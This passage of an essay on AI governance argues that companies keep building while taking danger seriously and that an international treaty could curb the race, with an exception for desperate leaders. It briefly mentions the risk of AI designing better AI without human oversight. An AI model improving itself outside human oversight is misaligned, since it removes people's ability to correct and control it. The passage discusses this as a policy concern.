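AI companies already show that people can take the danger seriously and keep building. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that designs better AI unsupervised. His company has postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety, according to 机器之心, but it has not stopped building. Companies that believe a rival will build the technology anyway can reason that it is better to be among the leaders.

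A treaty that stopped the leading developers would remove that excuse, so fewer informed governments would want to hold out than the present race suggests. The exception is a leader who already expects to be overthrown or killed. Even if he fully understood the danger, he might accept a 5 per cent chance of ending the world for a 95 per cent chance of survival. A threat to bomb his data centre would also frighten him less than it would other leaders.
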